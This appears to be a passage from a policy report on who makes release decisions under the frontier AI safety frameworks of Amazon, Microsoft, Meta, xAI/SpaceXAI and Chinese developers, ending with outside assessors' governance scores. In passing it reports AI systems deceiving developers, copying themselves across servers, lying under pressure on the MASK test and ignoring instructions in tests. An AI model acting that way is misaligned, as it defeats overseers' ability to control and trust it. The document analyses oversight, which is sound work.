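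At Amazon, the team that runs the tests must report "any evaluation that exceeds the Critical Capability Threshold" to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. This is the most precise sentence in Amazon's governance section, but it only covers who receives the information.

It is still worth having because the Chief Security Officer can't later claim that nobody told her about the danger, and an investigator would know whose files to request. The three recipients also have different interests. The senior vice president probably wants to launch the model, the security chief should worry about misuse and theft, and the lawyer should worry about liability. "Legal counsel" is the vaguest of the three titles, because it could mean the company's general counsel or any lawyer assigned to the project.

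Amazon requires a report when even one test result is above a threshold, although it says a single test usually isn't enough to determine whether a model has reached that threshold. Senior people should therefore hear of a possible danger before testers have confirmed it or ruled it out.

The testers have no equivalent duty when they find that a model falls just short of a threshold. Those results go through the normal launch process, and Amazon doesn't specify who reviews them. This could easily happen at Larkfield, because Amazon's biological threshold requires a model to enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and a test of written plans could hardly establish that. The testers could record a ratio of 2.4, conclude that the model was below the threshold, and never have to tell the security chief.

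### Who makes Amazon's go/no-go decision?

After a report, Amazon's senior leadership reviews the plan for reducing the risk and approves the safeguards before deployment. It also reviews the safeguard test results "as part of a go/no-go decision". Amazon does not say directly who makes that decision, but the natural reading is that senior leadership does.

Amazon may mean these three recipients when it refers to senior leadership, since it lists them in the sentence right after the duty to report to senior leadership. If so, the executive whose team built the model would share the decision with the security chief and a lawyer. But Amazon has not published a rule on whether all three must agree, so it is unclear whether the security chief could veto a decision or only object to it.

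Alternatively, the three may pass the report to more senior executives, perhaps including the chief executive. The phrase "senior leadership" fits that arrangement equally well. In that case, the Chief Security Officer would have no more power to stop a launch than a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

An outsider can't choose between these readings from the text, so the release decision is unassigned. The only function the framework states for Amazon's security chief is to receive a report, so the mention of her title does not show that she is responsible for catastrophic-risk decisions.

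Amazon's commitments also concern public deployment rather than training or internal use. This is a particular problem for its threshold on AI research, which a model reaches when it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous new models. Such a model could cause harm inside the company before anyone proposed to launch it. If a test showed that a model had reached the threshold, the senior vice president would receive a report, but Amazon has not promised that anyone would then decide whether its staff may keep using the model.

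Amazon planned to revisit the framework at least once a year. Nine months after the framework's publication, Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) still referred readers to the original version for its thresholds, tests and safeguards. Amazon could have kept to this plan without changing the governance section, because a review does not have to produce a new text.

### What could an outsider check?

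When a clause assigns a decision to a specific office, outsiders can discover that the company has broken it. If a leaked email showed that a product manager had released one of Meta's high-risk models without the Chief AI Officer's approval, Meta would clearly have broken its framework. If a product manager at Amazon made the same decision, the company could argue that she belonged to "senior leadership", or that senior leaders had approved the safeguards and left the launch to her.

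Microsoft is closer to Amazon on this point. An email showing that a junior employee had approved a model would embarrass Microsoft, but the company could reply that an Executive Officer had delegated the decision. An outsider would need to see the delegation to challenge that reply, and Microsoft has not promised to publish it.

Routine publications give outsiders more information about the tests than about the decision:

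- Meta promises a preparedness report for each frontier model that it releases. The report should include the model's rating, the reasons for deploying it and the internal process that recommended deployment. Outsiders can compare the results with Meta's published numbers, such as the 75% cybersecurity limit.
- Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification and information about the relevant tests. Outsiders can see whether the company says it reduced a high risk to medium, but they can't necessarily see who accepted that finding.
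- Amazon promises to publish information about its safety tests when it launches a frontier model. For its Nova Premier model, Amazon says that the firm Nemesys Insights took part in the weapons assessment and METR in the assessment of automated AI research. Their involvement makes the testing easier to trust, but neither firm had to approve the launch.

Meta's wording has an advantage even without a leak, because a journalist or regulator can find out who was Chief AI Officer on the day of a launch and ask that person why it went ahead. The Director of Alignment and Risk may be harder to identify, since companies publicise such appointments less often. A regulator dealing with Amazon would first have to ask the company which leaders made the decision, and it could take some time to answer.

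Companies have reasonable grounds for not naming job titles. A phrase such as "senior leadership", like Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function", stays accurate after a reorganisation and is hard to breach. This matters more now that misleading statements in a framework can bring civil liability in California. Publishing a title may also attract threats to the person who holds it, especially if a model later causes harm.

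However, the argument about reorganisation has become weaker. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes that large frontier developers must update their frameworks every year. They can correct an outdated title in each update. They could also assign the decision to an office "or its successor", which would allow for a reorganisation without hiding who decides.

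## Who are xAI's risk owners?

xAI has never published who its risk owners are. The company, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the Grok models, uses the term for people who have to reduce a particular risk and, since December 2025, watch for incidents. None of its four published frameworks gives the name or job title of an owner, and none lets an owner decide whether to release a model. All four leave that decision to "we" or "xAI", so it is unassigned. At least one outside assessor has nevertheless given the company a high score for having risk owners.

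SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The business took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI but set no date (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). These changes do not affect who is bound by the framework. XAI LLC issued the framework's latest version, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* explains that SpaceXAI is only a trading name of XAI LLC.

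### One clause in four versions

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there owners yet? | xAI intends to designate them | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication |
| Areas with an owner | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control, as examples | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Owners' duties | Reduce risks | Reduce risks | Reduce risks, audit how staff apply the framework, watch for incidents | Reduce risks, watch for incidents |
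| Section of the document | Responsibility for Risks | Responsibility for Risks | Governance Approach | Incident reporting |
| Release decision | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned |

In February 2025 xAI published a draft *Risk Management Framework* for future versions of Grok. In it, xAI wrote that it intended "to designate risk owners", for instance one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control. A reader could at least ask the company who was in charge of each area. Later versions of the clause have been less specific. If xAI had kept the draft wording and filled the posts, the cyber risk owner would have been close to a named office whose holder is not made public.

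xAI planned to update the draft within three months but took about six. In the version of 20 August, xAI (2025) wrote that "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners". The present tense suggests that the owners existed by then, although a company could "integrate the approach" before it had filled every post. xAI also dropped the three examples, so outsiders could no longer tell how many owners there were or whether cyber had one of its own.

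The August version also weakened the emergency steps listed under the same clause. In the draft, xAI would immediately notify law enforcement of an imminent threat, and would shut down a system if leaving it running made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. Under the August version, xAI only "may" take these steps. An owner who noticed an attack in progress could raise the alarm, but the framework did not require anyone to act on it.

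On 30 December 2025, two days before California's frontier AI act took effect, xAI (2025) reissued the document as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. Risk owners now had to carry out periodic audits "to enforce framework implementation". They also had to watch for critical incidents, using internal test results, automatic alerts and public comments on Musk's social network, X.

Auditing is a form of oversight, and this is the only time xAI has given its risk owners any of the five functions from the first section. Reducing a risk and watching for incidents don't involve judging whether a model has crossed a threshold or may go on sale.

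The audit duty was flawed because the person who had built the safeguards against cyberattacks would also have checked whether those safeguards followed the framework. The EU's Code of Practice separates the two jobs.

The current version took effect on 30 June 2026 and borrows much of its terminology from the Code. In it, xAI (2026) removed the audit duty and moved the clause on risk owners to the section on incident reporting. Owners must still reduce risks proactively, but the move gives more prominence to what they do after an incident. Reports from employees and users are now among the ways they may learn of an incident.

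Removing the audits may have been sensible, since owners no longer have to check their own work. But xAI did not assign the audits to another named office. It also removed the 2025 versions' promise that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. "Employee escalation" remains a source of information about incidents, though a skipped safety test might not count as an incident.

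### Who accepts the risk under the 2026 framework?

This part of the document names only the company as the decision-maker and does not mention the risk owners. It says that "xAI applies a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk" to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model. A later sentence says "the final decision" reflects an overall judgment of the evidence, but does not identify who makes that judgment.

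The governance section is a single paragraph. xAI writes that it "maintains internal governance structures and practices" designed to comply with the law and carry out the framework. These include managing risks throughout a model's life and conducting legal and compliance reviews. The paragraph mentions no committee, executive or board, and is about as informative as the equivalent paragraph in Google DeepMind's framework. xAI doesn't use even a general phrase like "the appropriate governance function" for the body that approves a release.

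The anonymous decision-maker also has more to judge than in 2025. The August and December versions allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure. The MASK limit was generous, but anyone with the results could have checked whether a model met both limits.

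Neither number is in the June 2026 version. xAI now refers to "risk tiers" and safety margins without specifying them. It also says it will do a full assessment at least once a year and "may" do smaller ones in between, such as when it releases an updated model. Deciding whether an update needs new tests is another responsibility that xAI assigns to no one.

### What it means to own the cyber risk

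xAI's earlier frameworks contain a useful example of a decision that a risk owner could not settle. In the February 2025 draft, the company wrote that a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use might still be worth releasing if it helped defenders more than attackers. The August and December versions kept the example but limited it to a release to trusted parties. None of the three versions assigned the comparison between attackers and defenders to the owner of the cyber risk, or to anyone else.

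Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, has a cyber risk owner and a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software. The owner has the model trained to refuse requests for attacks, adds filters and assigns staff to monitor its use. She concludes that a skilled criminal could still sometimes get past the filters, so she asks the company to restrict the model to security firms for three months. The head of product replies that many hospitals can't afford a security firm and would fix their systems sooner if they had the model themselves.

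The owner has done her job whichever of them is right. Choosing between the two launches means weighing attacks against repairs, and probably considering the company's revenue too. If the chief executive chooses the general launch, the owner keeps all her duties, including watching for the attacks she warned about. But xAI's rules would give her no power of her own to take the model offline, since they provide only that "we may" shut a system down.

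A company can have good reason to keep the release decision away from the risk owner. She would get the blame for a serious attack but little thanks for the flaws that hospitals managed to fix, so she might refuse too often. She is also responsible for only one risk, and the same launch may raise others. Someone with a wider view could decide better, provided the company has chosen that person and given them the owner's evidence. The framework doesn't show whether xAI has done either.

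Several owners may also be responsible for the same danger. xAI notes that many scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system depend on the system being good at hacking, for example to copy itself across servers. If cyber and loss of control have separate owners, both should worry about this ability, but each could assume that the other is dealing with it. In the June 2026 version, xAI acknowledges that its four areas of risk (the fourth is harmful manipulation) may overlap, but it does not specify which owner takes the lead when they do.

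These decisions have become more important since 2025. In December, xAI reported that independent tests had found its models worse than a human professional at offensive hacking, and it relied on training them to refuse harmful requests. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models in general could already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and running campaigns. It now uses filters and monitoring as well as refusal training.

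Yet xAI has not published a limit on how capable a model may be at hacking before the company restricts it. The February 2025 draft gave a score of 30% on Cybench as an example of such a limit, but xAI never adopted it. Cybench is a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and the best model at the time already scored 35%. The June 2026 version also omits the passage about helping defenders more than attackers, so it no longer shows how xAI would weigh the benefits to defenders against the benefits to attackers.

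### Has xAI or SpaceX named a safety lead?

xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba was the closest the company had to a publicly identified safety lead. The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff* described him as "research and safety lead" when he left in February 2026. That job title is the newspaper's description, and xAI's frameworks do not mention Ba or connect such a post to the risk owners. xAI does not appear to have announced a successor with responsibility for catastrophic risk.

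Ba left a week after SpaceX's takeover, during a reorganisation. CNA's *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that half of the 12 co-founders had gone by then. Musk told staff that the company would have four core areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to run a software company with AI agents. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes him as saying, "What matters is velocity and acceleration." Musk publicly identified the heads of Imagine and Macrohard, but the company has never identified the head of any risk area. A safety team could still exist inside or alongside these groups.

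Former employees claimed that Musk had dismantled the safety department. He replied that safety is everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), which is weak evidence because it is a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange's site. If he meant this literally, his reply is hard to reconcile with the framework, because the purpose of a risk owner is to make one person responsible for a particular risk.

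Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, gave a more detailed account of who made safety decisions before the takeover when he sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. He alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Ba, Kim's supervisor, disregarded this and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. Kim also says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. Neither company immediately responded to a request for comment, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*.

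These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, a senior research executive was deciding which safeguards Grok would get only weeks after xAI wrote that it was designating risk owners. It isn't clear from the report whether Ba, Kim or anyone else involved was one of those owners.

An undated advertisement for xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations* describes a more junior role. The manager leads a team that acts on violations of the company's terms of service in content and behaviour, and escalates cases "as needed". The advertisement mentions "minimizing existential risks" among the aims, but the work is mostly moderation. The manager might well supply a risk owner with information.

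### What the model cards and SpaceX's filings add

xAI publishes a model card for many of its releases, with test results and a description of the safeguards. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the conclusion is that "we believe" the model presents a low overall risk of malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) explains that the company tested the model's dangerous abilities, including hacking, in accordance with its framework. Both statements help outsiders check that testing took place, but neither identifies who accepted the results.

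SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, for a later model, returns to the argument about defenders. It states the company's goal as preserving legitimate uses, including "hardening critical infrastructure", and lists cyber as one of the safety areas it covers. Someone must have judged that these uses justified the remaining risk of attacks, but the card's statement of purpose again presents that judgment collectively, as "our goal".

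Musk can decide who is elected to the whole board of SpaceX, xAI's parent company, while he holds enough of the voting power, according to the *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026. He could therefore replace directors who tried to stop a model launch, so he is the person most likely to have the final say on Grok. But this is an inference from his shares, because the passage concerns shareholder votes and xAI's framework mentions neither Musk nor SpaceX.

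Musk also signed the White House accord, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but SpaceX does not appear to have announced the independent board committee that the accord calls for. The investor association CII (2026) noted in a letter to SpaceX that the company had told investors it would use exemptions from the stock exchange's rules requiring a majority-independent board and independent pay and nominating committees. SpaceX could still appoint independent directors to oversee AI risk, but Musk would control their re-election.

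## Do Chinese developers name anyone for frontier-risk decisions?

Chinese developers have published very little about who may release a model that could cause a catastrophe. None of the ten leading developers appears to have issued a frontier safety framework in Chinese or English by the end of 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has come closest to naming someone, when it put Yan Lin in charge of a new AI safety department in October 2026. Press reports on the department do not mention any power to block a model's release.

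Four of the ten developers began as AI start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are internet companies, and Huawei and Xiaomi are best known for phones and other hardware.

Eight Chinese developers have promised, through an industry association, to designate a leader responsible for AI safety, but not to publish who it is.

| Company | Promised to designate a safety leader? | Publicly identified leader for catastrophic risk |
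|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Yes, through its cloud company | Yan Lin, for the team that builds its models |
| Zhipu | Yes, and it also signed the Seoul commitments | None known |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei | Yes | None known |
| Moonshot, Xiaomi | Not among the known signatories | None known |

### Nothing published, or nobody designated?

At xAI the release decision is unassigned, because the company's clause about it doesn't say who decides. DeepSeek has no known clause. It may have an internal rule as precise as Anthropic's, or its chief executive may settle each launch informally, and outsiders can't tell which. For most Chinese developers the accurate entry is therefore "nothing published" rather than "unassigned".

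The evidence that no framework exists is strongest for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. In *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared eight developers with the EU's Code of Practice, including its rules on decisions, audit and oversight. It found no public safety framework at any of the three.

That comparison dates from November 2025 and did not cover the other seven companies. The evidence for those seven, and for the year since, is indirect. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, follows Chinese developers in a regular newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Its headlines up to 29 October 2026 mention Zhipu's staged release of a model, ByteDance's new department and Moonshot's curbs on offensive hacking with its Kimi models. None of them announces a company framework, which would have been bigger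 news than any of these.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also saw a gap. It wrote in the preface to its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that the industry urgently needed a comprehensive and systematic framework for action.

Chinese companies do publish other material on safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, Alibaba issued a report on its alignment measures, red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and content-screening tools. A report like this can explain how engineers make a model safer, but a frontier safety framework also has to cover what the company will do if their work isn't good enough.

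### The promise to designate a leader

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an association of AI companies, and CAICT runs its secretariat. The first of the six commitments is for each company to designate a "leader responsible" for AI safety and security and set up specialised teams to assess risks.

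Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese text seems to call for an individual. But it does not specify what the leader decides, and the other clauses don't settle the matter:

- **Testing** belongs to the specialised teams and to "red-teaming experts", who should test models before each release or update.
- **Threshold determinations** are unassigned. Companies promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but the text does not give anyone the job of judging whether a model has crossed one.
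- **The release decision** does not appear at all. Companies promise to test a model before its release, but not to hold it back if it does badly.
- **Oversight** appears only as a general reference to "all stakeholders".

The biggest difference between the Chinese and Seoul commitments is that the Seoul commitments tie release to residual risk, while the Chinese ones have no rule on release. Larkfield, the invented company with the biology test, could sign the Chinese commitments and change very little. It could appoint its head of testing as the responsible leader, set a baseline and finish its tests before 15 June. The chief executive could then choose the general launch with the existing filter, and it would be hard to show that she had broken a commitment.

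The fourth commitment includes "clear accountability assignments", but only in plans for responding to security incidents in a company's infrastructure. The fifth is to disclose safety governance measures. A company that interpreted this broadly would publish the leader's name and powers.

The signatories are legal entities, so some well-known developers are hard to recognise. In the English translation, DeepSeek appears as DeepQuest and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu. ByteDance signed through its cloud company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, although a separate team called Seed develops its models. A safety leader at Volcano Engine would formally fulfil the promise but might have no say over Seed. Moonshot and Xiaomi are not on the list.

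The alliance and its partners presented an updated version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The first five commitments, including the one on a responsible leader, stayed the same, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Companies also promised to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios", which the text did not define. Five more companies joined, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, but not Moonshot or Xiaomi.

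安全内参 (2025), a Chinese security news site, reported that CAICT would work with the signatories to carry out the commitments through disclosure and testing. For the first disclosures, CAICT's website summarised 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found "relatively generic" and lacking detailed insight into individual companies. Readers could learn that companies have safety teams, but not who leads Tencent's or what that person has the authority to refuse.

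DeepSeek promised in 2024 to designate a leader, but accounts of its later participation differ. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described the company as conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments. Concordia AI counted the five newcomers as additions to the original 17 signatories, which included DeepSeek. Both accounts could be right if the update did not require the original signatories to sign again.

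Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies signed a narrower set of commitments in February 2026, covering the safety of AI agents. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.

### Zhipu's unpublished threshold

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit itself (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By signing, it promised to publish a framework. Eighteen months later, the Future of Life Institute could not find one. AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was also "patchy".

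Zhipu seems to have internal rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, it has a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if safety tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. Somebody at the company must decide whether a model has exceeded the threshold, but Zhipu has not published the threshold or identified that person. The institute describes only a policy of notification, so it is unclear whether anyone must also stop the model.

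The institute counted 20 to 30 full-time technical staff in three safety teams at Zhipu, which preferred not to disclose their mission and scope. One is the post-training team. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after its main training. If this team also prepares models for release, some of Zhipu's safety staff are checking their own work.

Under this arrangement, unlike Anthropic's or OpenAI's, a Chinese regulator could know exactly who makes the threshold determination at Zhipu while the public does not. The state would then have a way to hold that person to account, but customers abroad, who can download many of Zhipu's models, would not.

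Zhipu also held back a model in August 2026. Inc. Russia reported that the company planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 up to two weeks late so it could finish strengthening the model's protections against offensive hacking, and described Zhipu as the first Chinese developer to cite safety as the reason for a delay. A later Lianhe Zaobao report, *研究：智谱AI成功模拟复杂网络攻击 测试中多次无视指令*, also mentions a two-week delay for extra safety tests. Neither article identifies who ordered the delay. Someone at Zhipu evidently had the authority to postpone a release, though the company had not published a rule granting it to anyone.

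### What can investors learn?

Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly traded, so they have to disclose more than their competitors do. In February 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* highlighted the two companies' listing documents as a new source on "AI safety narratives" inside major Chinese developers. Such narratives can show which dangers management takes seriously, but they don't necessarily identify the manager who can stop a launch.

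Hong Kong's corporate governance code makes the board of a listed company responsible for its risk management and internal controls. The directors of both companies therefore have a general duty of oversight that should cover a dangerous model, much as it covers fraud or a data leak. That duty does not mean that directors see the test results before a launch, and it does not give any one of them the release decision. A company could state who makes that decision in one sentence, for example by assigning frontier-risk decisions to a board committee or to the chief executive.

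MiniMax signed an agreement on 29 May 2026 that formally began its preparations for a second listing, on the Chinese mainland, and Zhipu is pursuing one too, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Both listings should produce new prospectuses. Companies are usually more careful in a prospectus than in a voluntary pledge, because investors can sue over false statements. If either company identified a safety decision-maker in its prospectus, that would be better evidence than a signature on the alliance's commitments.

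### The Shanghai framework and outside testing

China has a detailed framework for catastrophic risk, but it comes from a state-backed research institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a safety organisation, Concordia AI. They published version 1.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and several forms of loss of control, such as a model copying itself or deceiving its developers. For each danger, it uses "red lines" that a model must not cross and "early warning indicators" that come before them.

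The framework has six parts: risk identification, risk thresholds, risk analysis, risk evaluation, risk mitigation and governance. It describes itself as "a guideline for general-purpose AI model developers", so, like METR's template, it leaves each company to choose who fills the governance roles. The governance part therefore would not show who decides at Alibaba or Baidu.

None of the ten companies appears to have adopted it. The Future of Life Institute's finding on DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba came four months after it was published, by which time any of the three could have issued its own version. Companies may be using parts of it privately, since the tests are useful even to a developer that doesn't want to publish a commitment.

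The framework could still reach them through national standards. In March 2026 TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards, set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting.

In the meantime, outsiders have made some of the judgments that American and European frameworks expect from the developer:

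- Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tested 18 advanced models against the framework's red lines and warning indicators in 2025.
- In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for safety and security risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that nine of them came out as medium risk, and that CAICT anonymises most of its results.
- CAICT widened its tests in February 2026 to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, though it had not yet scheduled all of them.
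- Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform of its own and announced in August 2026 that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Independent testers have no launch date to meet, so they may judge a borderline result more honestly than Larkfield's two biologists could. But a developer can ignore their findings unless a regulator acts on them or someone inside the company has to respond. Anonymous ratings are especially easy to ignore, because customers can't ask the developer what it did about a bad one.

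### The responsible persons in Chinese law

Chinese law already requires companies to name people responsible for some other risks. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to appoint someone responsible for network security, and companies that register an algorithm with the internet regulator must identify who is responsible for its security. Large developers can therefore point to an officer for "safety", especially since the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. But these officers deal mainly with hacked servers, leaked data and banned content. One of them could correctly approve a chatbot that follows the content rules even if the same model could help someone make a pathogen. Such an officer decides on catastrophic risk only if the company also gives them the results of the model's biological-risk tests and the power to delay a launch.

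Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) suggests that this distinction matters in practice. It found that Chinese authorities still focused mainly on information security and content, and that the leading developers generally treated safety as a compliance matter. Several people consulted for the report argued that American restrictions on computing power make the problem worse by leaving developers with fewer resources for testing.

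Newer rules on ethics review come somewhat closer to covering release decisions. Measures from April 2026 require companies to set up AI ethics committees that review projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A committee that can refuse a project before work begins would be a collective body with real power. But approving a research project is different from accepting the residual risk of a finished model months later. Concordia AI also expected bodies such as CAICT to provide much of the operational detail in follow-up work.

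The government has also begun to pay more attention to catastrophic risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself and that the speed and direction of its development might escape human control. The document includes guidelines for developing models, principles for grading risks and a risk management framework for agents.

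The guidance is for the whole industry and does not have the force of law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could still use it to assess companies, and that companies that follow it would earn users' trust (陈, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*). If regulators do use it, they may start to ask companies who approved a particular model, though the answers could easily stay in government files.

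### ByteDance appoints a head of preparedness

ByteDance's Seed team told staff in an October 2026 email that it was creating a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin leads it and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. The department took over Seed's Responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models.

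Its remit explicitly covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, unlike that of an ordinary content or data security office. The staff will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests, train models to follow the rules, develop safeguards and monitor risks. They also plan to work with outside researchers and testers.

聯合新聞網's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* reports, citing the mainland news outlet The Paper, that Chinese developers had mostly left safety and alignment work to company-wide compliance departments. The Paper described Seed as the first frontier AI laboratory in China with a separate department for this work. That claim is somewhat uncertain because Zhipu has three safety teams, although they may not form a department.

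Seed also set out to hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised the department computing power and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build its frontier models, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*.

Yan Lin is named as responsible for testing models and building safeguards. The position resembles that of OpenAI's former head of preparedness, who also had no published power over releases. The reports don't identify who determines whether a model has reached a risk threshold or who approves a launch. The approver could be Wu, or ByteDance's chief executive, or the managers of the products that use Seed's models.

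Yan's staff will be much closer to the work than a compliance department. But their department is independent only in being separate from Seed's other teams, since Yan reports to Wu, whose models the department has to test. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk is in a similar position, but Meta's framework requires the director to agree to a model's risk level. ByteDance has not published an equivalent rule for Yan. Yan would presumably take any objection to a launch to Wu first, and ByteDance has not disclosed whether it would then reach anyone else.

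## How have outside assessors scored the developers?

Outside assessors have mostly given frontier developers low scores for risk governance, which covers who owns a risk, who decides about it and who checks the decision. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published risk governance scores for five companies. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 0%. xAI scored highest for clearly defined risk owners, at 75%, although it had never identified a risk owner. Anthropic scored 25% on that measure, OpenAI and Meta 10%, and Google DeepMind 0%.

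### The July 2025 scores

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) based a quarter of each company's safety framework score on risk governance. Within risk governance, decision-making counted for 25%; advice and challenge, audit, and oversight for 20% each; risk culture for 10%; and transparency for 5%.

These are the indicators closest to the question of who decides, with each one's share of the governance score:

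| Indicator | Share | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined owners for every key risk | 6.25% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Management risk committee that meets regularly | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Defined protocols for go/no-go decisions | 6.25% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Executive risk officer with sufficient resources | 3.4% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
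| Committee advising management on risk decisions | 3.4% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Board committee overseeing all risk decisions | 10% | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oversight bodies outside the board | 10% | 75% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Risk governance as a whole** | 100% | 48% | 38% | 16% | 15% | 23% |

The indicators for risk owners and for an executive officer carry little weight. xAI scored 75% on risk owners, which contributed fewer than 5 of its 23 points for governance. If it had scored 25%, it would still have finished ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta.

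The scorer was almost certainly SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI released ratings of the companies' frameworks that month, based on 65 criteria. The institute's indicators are numbered the same way as the criteria in a later SaferAI study.

### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups, one of which was risk governance. Each criterion received one of seven scores, from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed the results.

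Governance scores ranged from 7% for Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, to 49% for Anthropic. The median was 20%. A company that adopted its competitors' best-scoring existing clause for each governance criterion would have scored 75%.

Anthropic's score for the executive risk officer stayed at 75%, and the other four companies stayed at 0%. Anthropic's score for risk owners rose from 25% to 50%, while xAI's fell from 75% to 25%. Microsoft, which was not in the July table, led on risk owners with 75% because it gives risk decisions to senior executives, although it does not identify them.

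Anthropic's score must have risen mainly because of the grading, since the version of its policy that was graded, 2.2, did not change who decides. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed over time, but acknowledge that two careful graders could disagree over an ambiguous passage.

Small differences between companies also mean little because some of the study's scores are inconsistent. Its main table gives OpenAI 35% for governance and xAI 16%, while its discussion gives them 39% and 19%. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%.

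*Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024. At the time, SaferAI graded companies out of 5 and considered every public document, including research papers. It has since graded only the frameworks, so a company's position in 2024 is a poor baseline for judging its later progress.

There is little academic grading from outside SaferAI to compare with these results. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, 21 indicators and six possible grades, but does not grade any company.

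### Why xAI could lead on risk owners

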